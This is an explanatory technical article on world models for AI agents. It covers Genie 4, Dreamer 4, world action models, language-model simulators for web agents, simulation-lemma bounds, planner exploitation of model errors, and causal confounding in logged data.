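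DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and dialogue, lets users edit the scene by typing, and, according to DeepMind, has better physics. The Indian Express reported that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. DeepMind had claimed several minutes of consistency for Genie 3, so the doubling may refer to Genie 3's one-minute memory. kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4* instead gives two minutes as the length of an interaction, and notes that Genie 3 sessions stopped at 60 seconds when Google opened it to subscribers in January 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives the figure as "a few minutes of continuous interaction", so the exact limit is unclear.

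Much of what is new in Genie 4 comes from Gemini, Google's family of language models. Smartmania's *Genie 4* describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the frames as Genie generates them. Gemini breaks a goal into steps, checks whether each has succeeded, and revises the plan if the user intervenes. In a robotics experiment, a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, wrote a plan for a task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as text captions. The two models simulated Apollo, a humanoid robot, playing checkers.

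This arrangement could be a problem for testing robots. A caption such as "the robot moves its piece forward" describes an outcome, but a real robot needs commands for its joints. If Genie renders the caption, the video will tend to show the move succeeding, whether or not any available command would have achieved it. Checking and revising the plan may also make a scene succeed where a real attempt would have failed. DeepMind's page describes the robotics work as early and gives no success rates for it, so it is too soon to say how serious the problem is. An agent that sends ordinary movement commands, as SIMA did to Genie 3, would be less affected.

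Google DeepMind lists six limits:

- Details and objects can drift, especially in long sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around.
- Interactions among several independent characters are hard to simulate accurately.
- Real places do not come out perfectly.
- Text in the scene is often legible only if it was in the prompt.
- Sessions last minutes, not hours.
- Sound is not always accurate.

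The first two matter most to an agent. If a plate can change shape while a robot looks away, the robot may learn from events that could never happen. As The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* points out, two minutes is also short for a long training run, although Waymo has already built a driving simulator on Genie 3.

### Dreamer 4

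Dreamer 4 showed in 2025 that a simulator with a short memory can still train an agent for a long task. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent the same goal as DreamerV3, finding a diamond in *Minecraft*, but did not let it practise in the game. It had only 2,541 hours of video of paid players, with a record of their mouse and keyboard actions. The motivation was robotics, where a half-trained robot can break things while it practises.

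Training has three phases. First, a world model with 2 billion parameters learns to predict the video from past frames and actions. Next, Hafner and colleagues add a policy that copies the players and a reward model that predicts when a player completes one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log. Finally, the policy trains by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each rollout starts from a moment in the recordings, and a critic estimates the rewards that would follow its end, as in DreamerV3. Rollouts therefore don't have to include a whole search for a diamond, and a memory of 9.6 seconds is enough for the world model.

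The world model has to be fast, because the policy learns from a great many imagined frames. It makes each frame by starting from random noise and removing it in $K$ steps of size $d = 1/K$:

$$x_{\tau + d} = x_\tau + f(x_\tau, \tau)\, d.$$

$\tau$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean frame, and the network $f$ estimates the direction toward the clean frame. In a basic version of the model, 64 steps gave 0.8 frames a second on one graphics card. Cutting this to 4 steps raised the speed to 9.1 frames a second but worsened a standard video quality score from 306 to 875 (lower is better). Hafner and colleagues recovered most of the loss by training the network so that one large step lands where two steps of half the size would. With that and several other changes, the final model reached a score of 57 at 21 frames a second. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to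 cover Dreamer 4, still describes that model as slower to sample from than earlier Dreamer models.

Two design choices keep the simulator from making overly optimistic predictions. The part of the network that predicts the future has no access to the current task, so the task affects the predictions only through the policy's actions. The world model also trains on an unselected sample of clips, while the policy learns to copy clips in which a player succeeds at something. Hafner and colleagues used the unselected sample to avoid "optimistic generations", since a model trained only on successful attempts to fight a monster would be unlikely to predict defeat.

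They then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. With so few diamonds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. The closest comparison is a policy that started from Gemma 3, Google's vision-language model, and learned to copy the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, learned from about a hundred times as much footage, 270,000 hours of YouTube videos with inferred actions, and rarely got past making sticks.

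Imitation accounts for part of this success. Even before any imagined practice, a policy trained to copy the players did better starting from the world model than from Gemma 3. Practice then raised success rates further, especially for harder items, and helped the agent reach each item faster. Hafner and colleagues also did some of the long-term planning by giving the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading up to the diamond, so it did not have to work out that it needed an iron pickaxe first.

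In a separate test, a human player tried to complete 16 tasks inside each of several *Minecraft* models. The tasks included digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat.

| Model | Frames per second | Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 44 | 1.0 s | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 20 | 1.6 s | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | about 5 | 1.6 s | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 21 | 9.6 s | 14 of 16 |

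When the player placed a few blocks in the large version of Oasis, the model soon added a large structure that the player had not built. This is a reasonable guess about what a recording would show next, because people who place a few blocks often go on to build something. But it is useless to an agent that needs to know what placing one block will do. Dreamer 4 avoided this error, though items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves, which is a serious fault in a game about collecting items.

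Hafner and colleagues also measured how many action labels the world model needs. They trained each version on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied actions for only some of them, then scored it on a scale where 0% is performance with no action labels and 100% is performance with a full set. With 100 hours of labels, the model reached 85% on a measure of pixel accuracy and 100% on a measure of visual structure. They also tested a model with labels only for the game's ordinary landscapes. It reached 76% and 80% in two other regions, a lava-filled underworld and a land of black towers, which it had seen only in unlabelled video. A small labelled set may therefore be enough to make a large video collection usable. But these scores compare predictions with what human players went on to do, so they are a weaker test of how well the model predicts the results of actions that people rarely take.

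### World action models

A *world action model* predicts the future and the action together. Zhang and colleagues define it as a policy that generates its actions in combination with a prediction of what the robot will observe. Where a world model gives $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$, with the action as an input, a world action model gives

$$p(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+H},\; a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1} \mid o_t, \ell),$$

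where $\ell$ is an instruction such as "put the glass in the sink" and $H$ is the number of steps. The action is now an output.

Designs differ in how closely they tie the two outputs together. In the simplest, a video generator produces a clip of the task being done, and a second network works out which commands would take the robot from each frame to the next. The video generator can learn from footage without action labels, but any mistake in the clip carries over to the commands. Some systems save time by passing the generator's internal features to the second network before the clip is complete, which makes the plan harder to inspect. Others use one network for both outputs, which helps the action match the predicted video but requires recordings of robots with their commands, which are scarce. A fourth group predicts video only during training, as an extra task.

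The difference from a simulator shows up when someone wants to ask about a different action. Given the instruction about the glass, a world action model might return a video of a two-handed carry and the commands to go with it. An engineer who wants to know what would happen with one hand has nowhere to enter that action. Probability theory offers a way around this in principle, since

$$p(o \mid a, o_t, \ell) = \frac{p(o, a \mid o_t, \ell)}{p(a \mid o_t, \ell)}.$$

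But if nobody in the training data ever used one hand, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. The instruction also biases the prediction toward success. In recordings labelled "put the glass in the sink", the glass nearly always ends up there, so a model trained on them will tend to predict that it does. This is a problem for a planner that compares many actions, because it needs accurate forecasts of the bad ones.

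Some networks can act as a controller, a simulator or an evaluator of outcomes, all with the same architecture. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* cites Nvidia's Cosmos Policy as an example in its report on a Fudan University-led survey of about a hundred papers. According to the survey, world action models generalize better to unfamiliar objects than policies that map images directly to actions, and they can learn from first-person videos of everyday life. But it found no controlled study that compares the designs under the same conditions.

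Speed is another problem. DreamZero, one of these models, makes about seven predictions a second, while traditional robot controllers run about fifty times a second. The generated videos can also look convincing without showing movements a robot could carry out. On one benchmark that tests for this, many visually convincing models had success rates near zero.

### Language models as simulators for software agents

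An agent booking a flight only needs to know that clicking a button will bring up a list of nonstop flights, not what every pixel of the next web page will be. A language model can often predict this in words because its training text describes so many websites and programs.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) introduced WebDreamer, a web agent that uses a language model as a simulator. The model describes what would probably happen after each candidate action, and the agent takes the action whose predicted result looks best for the user's request. The usual alternative, tree search, tries actions on the actual site and goes back when they lead nowhere. Going back is often impossible on a live site, where an agent can't simply undo a purchase or a message. WebDreamer did substantially better than agents that act without looking ahead on three benchmarks. It was competitive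 with tree search and four to five times as efficient.

A smaller model can also serve as the simulator. The same researchers trained Dreamer-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 3.1 million synthetic examples of web interactions, and it performed about as well as GPT-4o, then a leading model from OpenAI. After further training on a specific set of sites, it outperformed GPT-4o.

SimuRA, a system that Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SIMURA*, present as a general design for agents, separates the work into more parts. An encoder summarizes the web page in plain language. A policy proposes several actions, a world model predicts the summary that would follow each one, and a critic judges how much progress that would be toward the user's goal. Another module, the actor, turns the chosen action into an actual click or keystroke. If the planner looks one step ahead, it picks the action $a'$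 that maximizes

$$\sum_{\hat s} p(\hat s \mid \hat s_t, a')\, v(\hat s),$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the summary of the current page, $\hat s$ is a possible next summary and $v$ is the critic's score.

Suppose a user wants a cheap nonstop flight. Applying the "nonstop" filter has a 90% chance of leading to a page the critic scores at 0.7 and a 10% chance of leading to an error page scored at 0.1, so its expected score is 0.64. Clicking the cheapest flight has a 30% chance of finding a nonstop one, scored at 0.9, and a 70% chance of finding one with a stop, scored at 0.2. Its expected score is 0.41, so the agent applies the filter.

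Proposed actions in SimuRA can be broader than a click, such as "explore the website". Deng and colleagues prefer broader actions because one can replace several predictions, each of which could go wrong. A broader action also makes the agent's intention explicit, whereas a click on a flight might mean looking at the price or committing to buy. But the encoder's summary can leave out details that matter later. If it drops a line saying that the fare is nonrefundable, neither the world model nor the critic can use that information.

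On FlightQA, a flight-search test that Deng and colleagues built, SimuRA succeeded 32.2% of the time, while a popular open-source web agent never succeeded. The two systems differ in many ways besides simulation, so a better comparison is with a version of SimuRA that reasons step by step without simulating outcomes. Simulation raised the completion rate by up to 124% over that version. All the experiments used models from 2024. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that newer reasoning models show some signs of planning by themselves, so a separate simulator could help less now.

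Looking ahead also takes more computation than acting immediately. With five candidate actions and one step of look-ahead, a straightforward version calls a language model once to propose the actions, five times to predict their outcomes and five times to score them. That makes 11 calls, compared with one for a simple agent. Longer plans multiply the number of predictions. The extra time may be worthwhile before the agent makes a payment, but not before it scrolls down a page. If the same language model predicts and scores the outcomes, a single misunderstanding of the site can affect both steps.

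### Pixels or abstract states

Genie generates images, V-JEPA 2-AC predicts abstract features and SimuRA predicts sentences. Researchers disagree about which of these a general world model should use. In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue that a world model should simulate "all actionable possibilities of the real world" to support reasoning and acting. They criticize several existing approaches and propose their own design, PAN. It would build on a language model, and its internal states would mix continuous numbers with discrete symbols at several levels of detail. PAN would be trained with a *generative loss*, which compares its predictions with actual observations, such as images.

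The main argument for such a loss is that it prevents the collapse that V-JEPA 2 has to guard against. If $h$ is the encoder and $g$ the predictor, the error

$$\lVert g(h(o_t), a_t) - h(o_{t+1}) \rVert$$

vanishes when $h$ and $g$ always output the same constant. Adding a decoder $d$ and measuring $\lVert d(g(h(o_t), a_t)) - o_{t+1} \rVert$ closes off that solution, because a constant cannot reproduce images that differ. V-JEPA 2 relies on a safeguard in its training procedure instead, whereas a comparison with real images makes collapse costly in itself. An image is also easier for a person to check. Anyone can see that a predicted plate has vanished, but hardly anyone could tell from a list of features.

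The case for abstract states, which Yann LeCun has championed, is that most of an image is irrelevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues note that a model of raw observations may have to represent changes in lighting, texture and background as well as the movement of objects. A pixel loss can also give little weight to small details that matter. A crack 40 pixels long takes up about 0.06% of a 256-by-256 image, so missing it barely increases the training loss, though it may determine whether a plate survives being stacked. Predicting images also takes a lot of compute. The survey that The Decoder covered describes abstract prediction as one of the most promising ways to reduce it, and V-JEPA 2-AC planned much faster than a video generator in the test by Assran and colleagues.

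The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Dreamer 4 predicts compressed frames rather than pixels, but its tokenizer must be able to reconstruct the image. PAN would also predict in a latent space and check its predictions against observations. So the disagreement is largely about whether training should include reconstruction, and the evidence is mixed. Removing reconstruction made DreamerV3 perform much worse, but V-JEPA 2-AC works without it. These systems differ in so many other ways that neither result settles the question.

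The choice also depends on what a model is for. A designer who knows the task can leave out whatever doesn't affect it, as MuZero does. A general model has to serve objectives nobody has chosen yet, so discarding details is risky. A plate's color, for example, is irrelevant to clearing a table but essential to sorting the dishes by color. Keeping every detail takes a lot of computation, so combining abstract and detailed models is attractive. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects more hybrids in which Gemini writes text and code and Genie uses them to simulate reality at different levels of abstraction, according to Punto Informatico's *Genie 4 di Google porta suoni e fotorealismo nelle simulazioni*. With such a hybrid, an agent could plan a trip in text and generate images only when it has to pick up a suitcase.

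## What theory says about acting on an imperfect model

Every simulator described so far makes mistakes, and an agent that relies on one needs to know how much those mistakes can hurt its performance. The *simulation lemma* gives a partial answer. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 while studying how an agent should explore an unfamiliar environment. Lobel and Parr (2024) state it in a standard form and then improve on it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

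### The simulation lemma

Take two environments with the same states and actions, the real one and the model, and let every reward lie between 0 and 1. Let $V$ be the expected discounted total reward of some policy in the real environment, and $\hat V$ the same policy's total in the model. Then

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward. $\epsilon_T$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each possible next state, maximized over all current states and policies. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter, and it is also the largest total reward a policy can earn.

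For a discount of 0.99, perfect reward predictions and an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.001, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.001 / (2 \times 0.01^2) = 4.95$, on a scale that runs up to 100. An $\epsilon_T$ of 0.001 means that the model assigns at most 0.0005 of the probability to the wrong states, since $\epsilon_T$ counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added. If the model is wrong about once in 2,000 steps, its estimate of a policy's value can therefore be off by almost 5% of the scale. An error of 0.001 in the rewards would add only 0.1 to the bound.

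Lobel and Parr show that the original bound is too loose, because it lets a rollout that has already gone astray go astray again at full cost. With an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.05, it allows an error of 247.5 on the same 100-point scale. Their replacement is

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

which gives 4.72 in the example and 71.2 when $\epsilon_T$ is 0.05. They also construct a case that reaches this bound exactly, so no smaller one can hold in general. In a kitchen version of their case, a robot earns 1 point per step for as long as it holds a plate. The real robot never drops the plate and earns 100. The model's robot drops it with probability 0.0005 at each step, earns nothing afterwards, and averages 95.28.

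The same per-step error does far more damage when the agent cares about the distant future:

| Discount | Largest possible total | Original bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as share of largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4.95 | 4.72 | 4.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 499.5 | 333.1 | 33% |

An agent usually uses its model to choose a policy, not just to evaluate one, and this doubles the possible loss. The model may undervalue the best policy by up to 4.72 points and overvalue the chosen one by up to the same amount, so the chosen policy could be about 9.4 points worse than the best.

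The main weakness of the lemma is its assumption that $\epsilon_T$ holds in every state, including states that nobody has recorded. No test on recorded data can establish that. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that uses the model's average error on its data, plus a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derive a bound of this kind. For rewards of at most 1,

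$$V \;\ge\; \hat V - \left[\frac{2\gamma(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the average share of probability that the model misplaces on the recorded states, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest share of its choices, in any state, on which the new policy differs from the old one.

With a discount of 0.99 and an $\epsilon_m$ of 0.0005, a policy identical to the old one could do up to 9.9 points worse than the model predicts. If the new policy acts differently one time in a thousand, the limit rises to 49.9. At one time in a hundred it is 410, which is four times the largest possible total, so the formula guarantees nothing. Actual losses are usually much smaller, but the formula shows why a model's accuracy on its own data is weak evidence about a policy that has learned to behave differently.

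### Short rollouts and replanning

Lobel and Parr also give the lemma for an agent that acts for exactly $H$ steps without discounting, where the original form of the bound is $\epsilon_R H + \epsilon_T H(H-1)/4$. The reward error grows in proportion to $H$, but the transition error grows roughly with $H^2$, because a longer rollout is more likely to have gone off course and has more steps on which to collect the wrong reward. With an $\epsilon_T$ of 0.001, the transition error adds at most about 0.02 points over 10 steps, 2.5 over 100 and 250 over 1,000.

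A neural network may do worse than its accuracy on recorded data suggests, because its error may grow with each step once a rollout drifts into states absent from that data. Janner and colleagues replayed 1,000 times, in their learned model, a 450-step sequence of actions that made Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, hop along. The predictions spread further and further apart until the regular rhythm of the hops was hard to recognize.

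Their remedy, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), starts each rollout from a state that the agent really visited and runs the model for only $k$ steps. Their bound on how much this can overestimate a policy simplifies to

$$2\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error in the states that the new policy visits. A longer rollout relies less on where the old policy happened to go but accumulates more model error. It follows that one more step is worth taking as long as $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$ is greater than $\epsilon_{m'}$. With a discount of 0.99 and a model error half the size of the policy change, the best length is 69 steps. With a model error larger than the policy change, it is zero, which means not using the model at all.

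Janner and colleagues found that if they assumed the worst about the model's error under a new policy, the best rollout length was always zero. They then measured that error by training models on data from one policy and testing them on later ones. The error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly for models with more training data, which can justify short rollouts.

In experiments with MBPO, very short rollouts worked surprisingly well. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC, the same learning algorithm without a model, did after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate enough to use but produced worse policies than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective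 learning.

Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that with no look-ahead, the error in predicted reward is smallest but the policy is chosen without regard to later rewards. A critic like DreamerV3's can estimate those rewards, though it makes errors too. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to vary the rollout length based on estimates of where the model is reliable. *Reinforcement Learning* describes models that predict a whole stretch of future states at once, so no prediction has to serve as the input to the next.

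Replanning after each action keeps rollout errors from building up, and it let V-JEPA 2-AC reach its targets despite its model's errors. But replanning comes too late if the robot has already dropped a plate. It also doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake in every plan, such as predicting that the robot will fit between two chairs when the gap is too narrow.

### Model exploitation

A planner picks the plan with the best predicted score. A plan may score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and the harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to find plans that score well because of the model's errors.

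Suppose a planner chooses among plans that are all equally good, each with a true value of 0. The model's score for each plan is its true value plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is unbiased because its errors average zero. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score averages about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the best-looking of 100 plans appears, on average, about 12.5 points better than it is.

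The agent is overconfident in this case, but this does no harm because all the plans are equally good. Overconfidence leads to worse choices when the model is more accurate about some plans than others. If we add one familiar plan that is truly worth 1 and that the model scores correctly, the agent chooses it only if no unfamiliar plan has an error above 1. The agent chooses the familiar plan 18% of the time when there are 10 unfamiliar plans, and about three times in a hundred million when there are 100. Using more computation to consider more unfamiliar plans makes the decision worse, because each one is another chance for the model to overestimate a plan's value.

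Real errors are rarely independent. Two plans that differ by a few millimetres will have nearly the same error, so 1,000 candidates may amount to only a few dozen independent ones. But a planner that refines its candidates over several rounds, as V-JEPA 2-AC's does, can home in on an error once it has found one, and so can a policy trained in a model for millions of imagined steps. Planners and policies can exploit errors in the reward in the same way.

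### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to train several models and average their predictions. If five models have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.45, and the best-looking of 100 equally good plans is overestimated by 1.1 instead of 2.5. But models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. If half the variance of their errors is common to all five, the overestimate only falls to 1.9. Training also takes several times as much computation, and using the models takes more if every one has to make a prediction. Janner and colleagues avoid the extra computation in use by picking one model at random for each prediction, so a policy can't depend on a quirk of any single model.

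With this ensemble and short rollouts, they found little sign of exploitation. On Hopper, the model's predicted returns closely tracked the policy's actual returns, and across all their tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. They tested on simulated bodies with exact sensors, which are easier to predict than a cluttered kitchen.

Another remedy is pessimism, where the planner subtracts from each plan's score a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty. It can estimate that uncertainty from how much an ensemble of models disagrees. With a penalty of three standard deviations in the example above, an unfamiliar plan needs an error above 4 to beat the familiar one. Even with 100 unfamiliar plans, the planner makes the right choice 99.7% of the time. But suppose one unfamiliar plan is truly worth 3. After the penalty, its score averages 0, and it beats the familiar plan only about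 one time in six. A pessimistic agent also tends not to collect the data that would reduce its uncertainty, because it avoids trying the plan. And the penalty fails if the models in the ensemble agree but are all wrong. Yang lists the need for pessimism among the drawbacks of learning from a fixed set of recordings, along with unstable training and sensitivity to settings.

A third approach is to keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, where the model has been accurate. This makes $\epsilon_\pi$ small but rules out most of what a better policy might do differently. If the recorded people never stacked plates, the robot won't discover that stacking is faster. Collecting new real data as the policy changes removes that restriction but requires more real trials.

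### When a log does not show what an action does

The bounds above assume that the model's errors are about what actions do. But a model can fit its recordings perfectly and still be wrong about what actions do, as with the full and nearly empty glasses. In a driving log, braking may come just before collisions because drivers brake when they see danger. If the car's sensors missed the danger, the log doesn't show why the driver braked, and a model trained on it could wrongly predict that braking causes collisions.

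The numbers in this example are exaggerated. The log contains 10,000 moments when the road looks clear to the sensors. In 200 of them, only the driver can see a hazard, such as a child behind a parked van.

| Situation | Moments | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, driver brakes | 180 | 18 |
| Hazard, driver does not brake | 20 | 12 |
| No hazard, driver brakes | 490 | 0 |
| No hazard, driver does not brake | 9,310 | 0 |

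The log shows 18 collisions in 670 moments of braking (2.7%) and 12 in 9,330 moments without braking (0.13%), but it doesn't record the hazard. A model trained on it will therefore predict that braking makes a collision about 20 times as likely. Braking actually cuts the risk by a factor of about six, since braking in all 10,000 moments would lead to about 20 collisions and never braking would lead to about 120.

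The reason is that a driver's decision to brake is evidence of a hazard, and an agent's decision is not. If $U$ is the hidden hazard, $H$ the recorded history and $Y$ the outcome, the model learns

$$P(Y \mid H, a) = \sum_u P(u \mid H, a)\,P(Y \mid H, a, u),$$

whereas the agent needs

$$P(Y \mid H, do(a)) = \sum_u P(u \mid H)\,P(Y \mid H, a, u).$$

A hazard is present in 27% of the moments when drivers brake, but in only 2% of the moments when an agent brakes for its own reasons. A *confounder* is a variable, such as $U$, that influences both the action and the outcome. The available data and assumptions *identify* $P(Y \mid H, do(a))$ when they determine its value.

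Policies that copy drivers have a related problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes an imitator that learns to brake when the brake indicator is already on. Braking and the indicator go together in the data because the same hazard caused both, but the indicator is no use for deciding when to start braking.

An agent can create a confounder in its own data. In an example from *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020), an agent can stay at home and earn 0.6, or enter a forest where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, and running away earns 0. Because the agent has mostly hugged teddies and run from grizzlies, a model that predicts reward from the sequence of actions alone, without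 predicting which bear appears, will learn that going to the forest and hugging earns almost 1. The agent therefore goes to the forest, where it would average 0.25 if it committed to a hug in advance and only 0.5 if it looked first.

Rezende and colleagues call this a *partial model* because it leaves out observations that the policy used, and they name MuZero as a notable example. When the environment has chance events, this omission can make a compact model wrong about actions, however much data it has. The problem doesn't arise in deterministic environments.

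### What experiments and causal assumptions add

Choosing actions at random breaks the link between the hazard and the decision to brake. In the driving example, if the car braked at 1,000 randomly chosen moments and didn't brake at 1,000 others, there would be about 2 collisions in the first group and 12 in the second, so the true effect of braking would be fairly clear. But nobody could run such an experiment on a public road.

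Engineers can test the effects of an action in a simulator. *BranchDrive* (2026) reruns a route in CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator, and forces the car either to brake or to accelerate straight ahead. Each rerun uses the same route, scenario and random seed, so differences in outcome should come mostly from the forced action, although the reruns do not restore the simulator's full internal state. The predictions cover only the 2.5 seconds of forced action, and the triggering situations do not represent the full range of road hazards. A model trained this way also learns the effects of actions in CARLA, which may differ from their effects on a real road.

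Without an experiment, causal assumptions can sometimes take its place. If the log included a variable $Z$ that accounts for everything linking the hazard to the driver's choice, the effect would follow from

$$P(Y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(Y \mid z, a).$$

Statisticians call this *backdoor adjustment*. If someone had labelled every hazard that the drivers saw, the formula would correctly give $0.02 \times 10\% = 0.2\%$ for braking and $0.02 \times 60\% = 1.2\%$ for not braking. The adjustment works only if each action sometimes occurs for every value of $Z$. If drivers had braked for every hazard, the log would contain no information about what happens when they don't. Someone also has to know that the labels are complete, which they can't learn from the log.

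An agent that collects its own data has an advantage here, because its designers know how it chooses actions. Rezende and colleagues propose recording a quantity that carries all of the internal state's influence on the action, and giving it to the model. This quantity can serve as $Z$, so the model can stay compact without being confounded.

If neither an experiment nor a suitable $Z$ is available, the data may still limit the answer to a range. Every collision that followed braking in the log would also have happened under a rule of always braking. We don't know what braking would have done in the other moments, so anywhere from none to all of them might have ended in a collision. This gives a collision rate between 0.18% and 93.5% for always braking, and the same reasoning gives 0.12% to 6.8% for never braking. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from this log alone which rule is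 safer.

### What robust agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent robust to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, even if that model isn't explicit.

A causal graph represents the environment as a set of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. A *local intervention* changes one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others, for instance by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. If it chooses optimally after every local intervention and every random mixture of them, its choices are enough to identify the graph and the probabilities of all the variables that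 influence the utility.

The proof finds the exact mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. In a simplified example, a driver loses 1 point for braking and 50 points for not braking when there is a hazard, so the driver should brake when the probability of a hazard is above 2%. An experimenter tells the driver that with probability $q$ someone will place a hazard on the road, and that otherwise nothing will change. If the driver starts braking at $q = 1\%$, then $0.01 + 0.99h = 0.02$, where $h$ is the ordinary hazard rate. The experimenter can therefore work out from the driver's choices alone that $h$ is about 1%.

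The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The best decision must depend on the environment, so that adapting to changes is not trivial.
- The agent must cope with local interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it cannot observe.
- The agent's decision must not influence the variables that affect its utility. A doctor's diagnosis may satisfy this, but a robot moving plates does not.
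- The utility function must be known.

Even then, the theorem holds only for "almost all" environments. One exception is an environment with a variable that affects the spread of the utility but never its average. For agents that are slightly worse than optimal, Richens and Everitt show that the recovered model is approximate. It may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small. They expected that the restriction on the agent's influence could be removed, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions affect the environment.

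The theorem does not imply that training for high reward will produce such an agent. If the training data don't identify the causal model, no algorithm can use those data alone to learn a policy that is robust to all these changes. An agent trained only on the driving log would need additional assumptions or its own experiments. The theorem also does not imply that a robust agent contains an explicit causal graph. The agent's policy carries the same information as one, but that information may be hard to extract in practice because the proof requires testing the agent under a great many changes.

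*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a related conclusion while assuming weaker performance. Its agents bet on whether an action will lead to a particular state more than $k$ times in $n$ attempts. If they bet well on average over many tests, one can estimate the transition probabilities from their bets, with an error that shrinks as $n$ grows. When $n$ is 1, they can bet well without an accurate model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals.

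### Better predictions and worse decisions

A model is usually trained to predict accurately, but an agent uses it to choose well. This gap is called *objective mismatch*. Suppose a robot can carry plates in two trips, which is worth 10 points, or in one stack, which is worth 9. One model scores these plans at 9.4 and 9.6, so each score is off by 0.6, and the robot chooses the stack. A second model scores them at 15 and 14, so each score is 5 too high, and the robot correctly makes two trips. The second model is much less accurate, but its errors cancel when the robot compares the plans.

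This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which guarantees good decisions if the model's errors are small enough everywhere, but doesn't show which of two models with larger errors will lead to better decisions. A training loss can also fall while the model misses a small detail that matters, such as a crack in a plate. RoboJEPA's two-step models may be an example, since the larger ones predicted better but didn't plan clearly better.

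One response is to use a value-equivalent model like MuZero's. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that practising in such a model can lead to the best policy if the agent explores widely enough. Another response is to train a general model, which can still be used for other rewards, and test it by its decisions. Chu and colleagues define the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it enables. Measuring decision quality takes more work than comparing predicted frames with recorded ones, because someone has to run the planner and score the results.

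### Which questions an accurate model answers

Even a model that gives the correct probabilities for every action leaves some questions about consequences open, such as whether swerving would have prevented a particular crash. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that driving models usually predict what would have happened using only the video from before the driver's choice. If a red car then came out of a side street, the model may generate a plausible future without it. The researchers reran scenes in the CARLA simulator with a different action to get the correct outcome, and predictions from two kinds of model failed to match it. Adding evidence from the later footage brought the predictions much closer. The test covers only about a second, which gives other drivers little time to react.

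More experiments would not always settle such a question. Suppose braking and swerving each lead to a crash half the time. They may fail in the same situations, for example on ice, or in opposite ones. Random trials would show a 50% crash rate for both actions either way, but a driver who braked and crashed would have avoided the crash by swerving only if the two actions fail in opposite situations. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities do not generally determine what would have happened under a different action. Answering that requires further assumptions about how chance events affect both actions.

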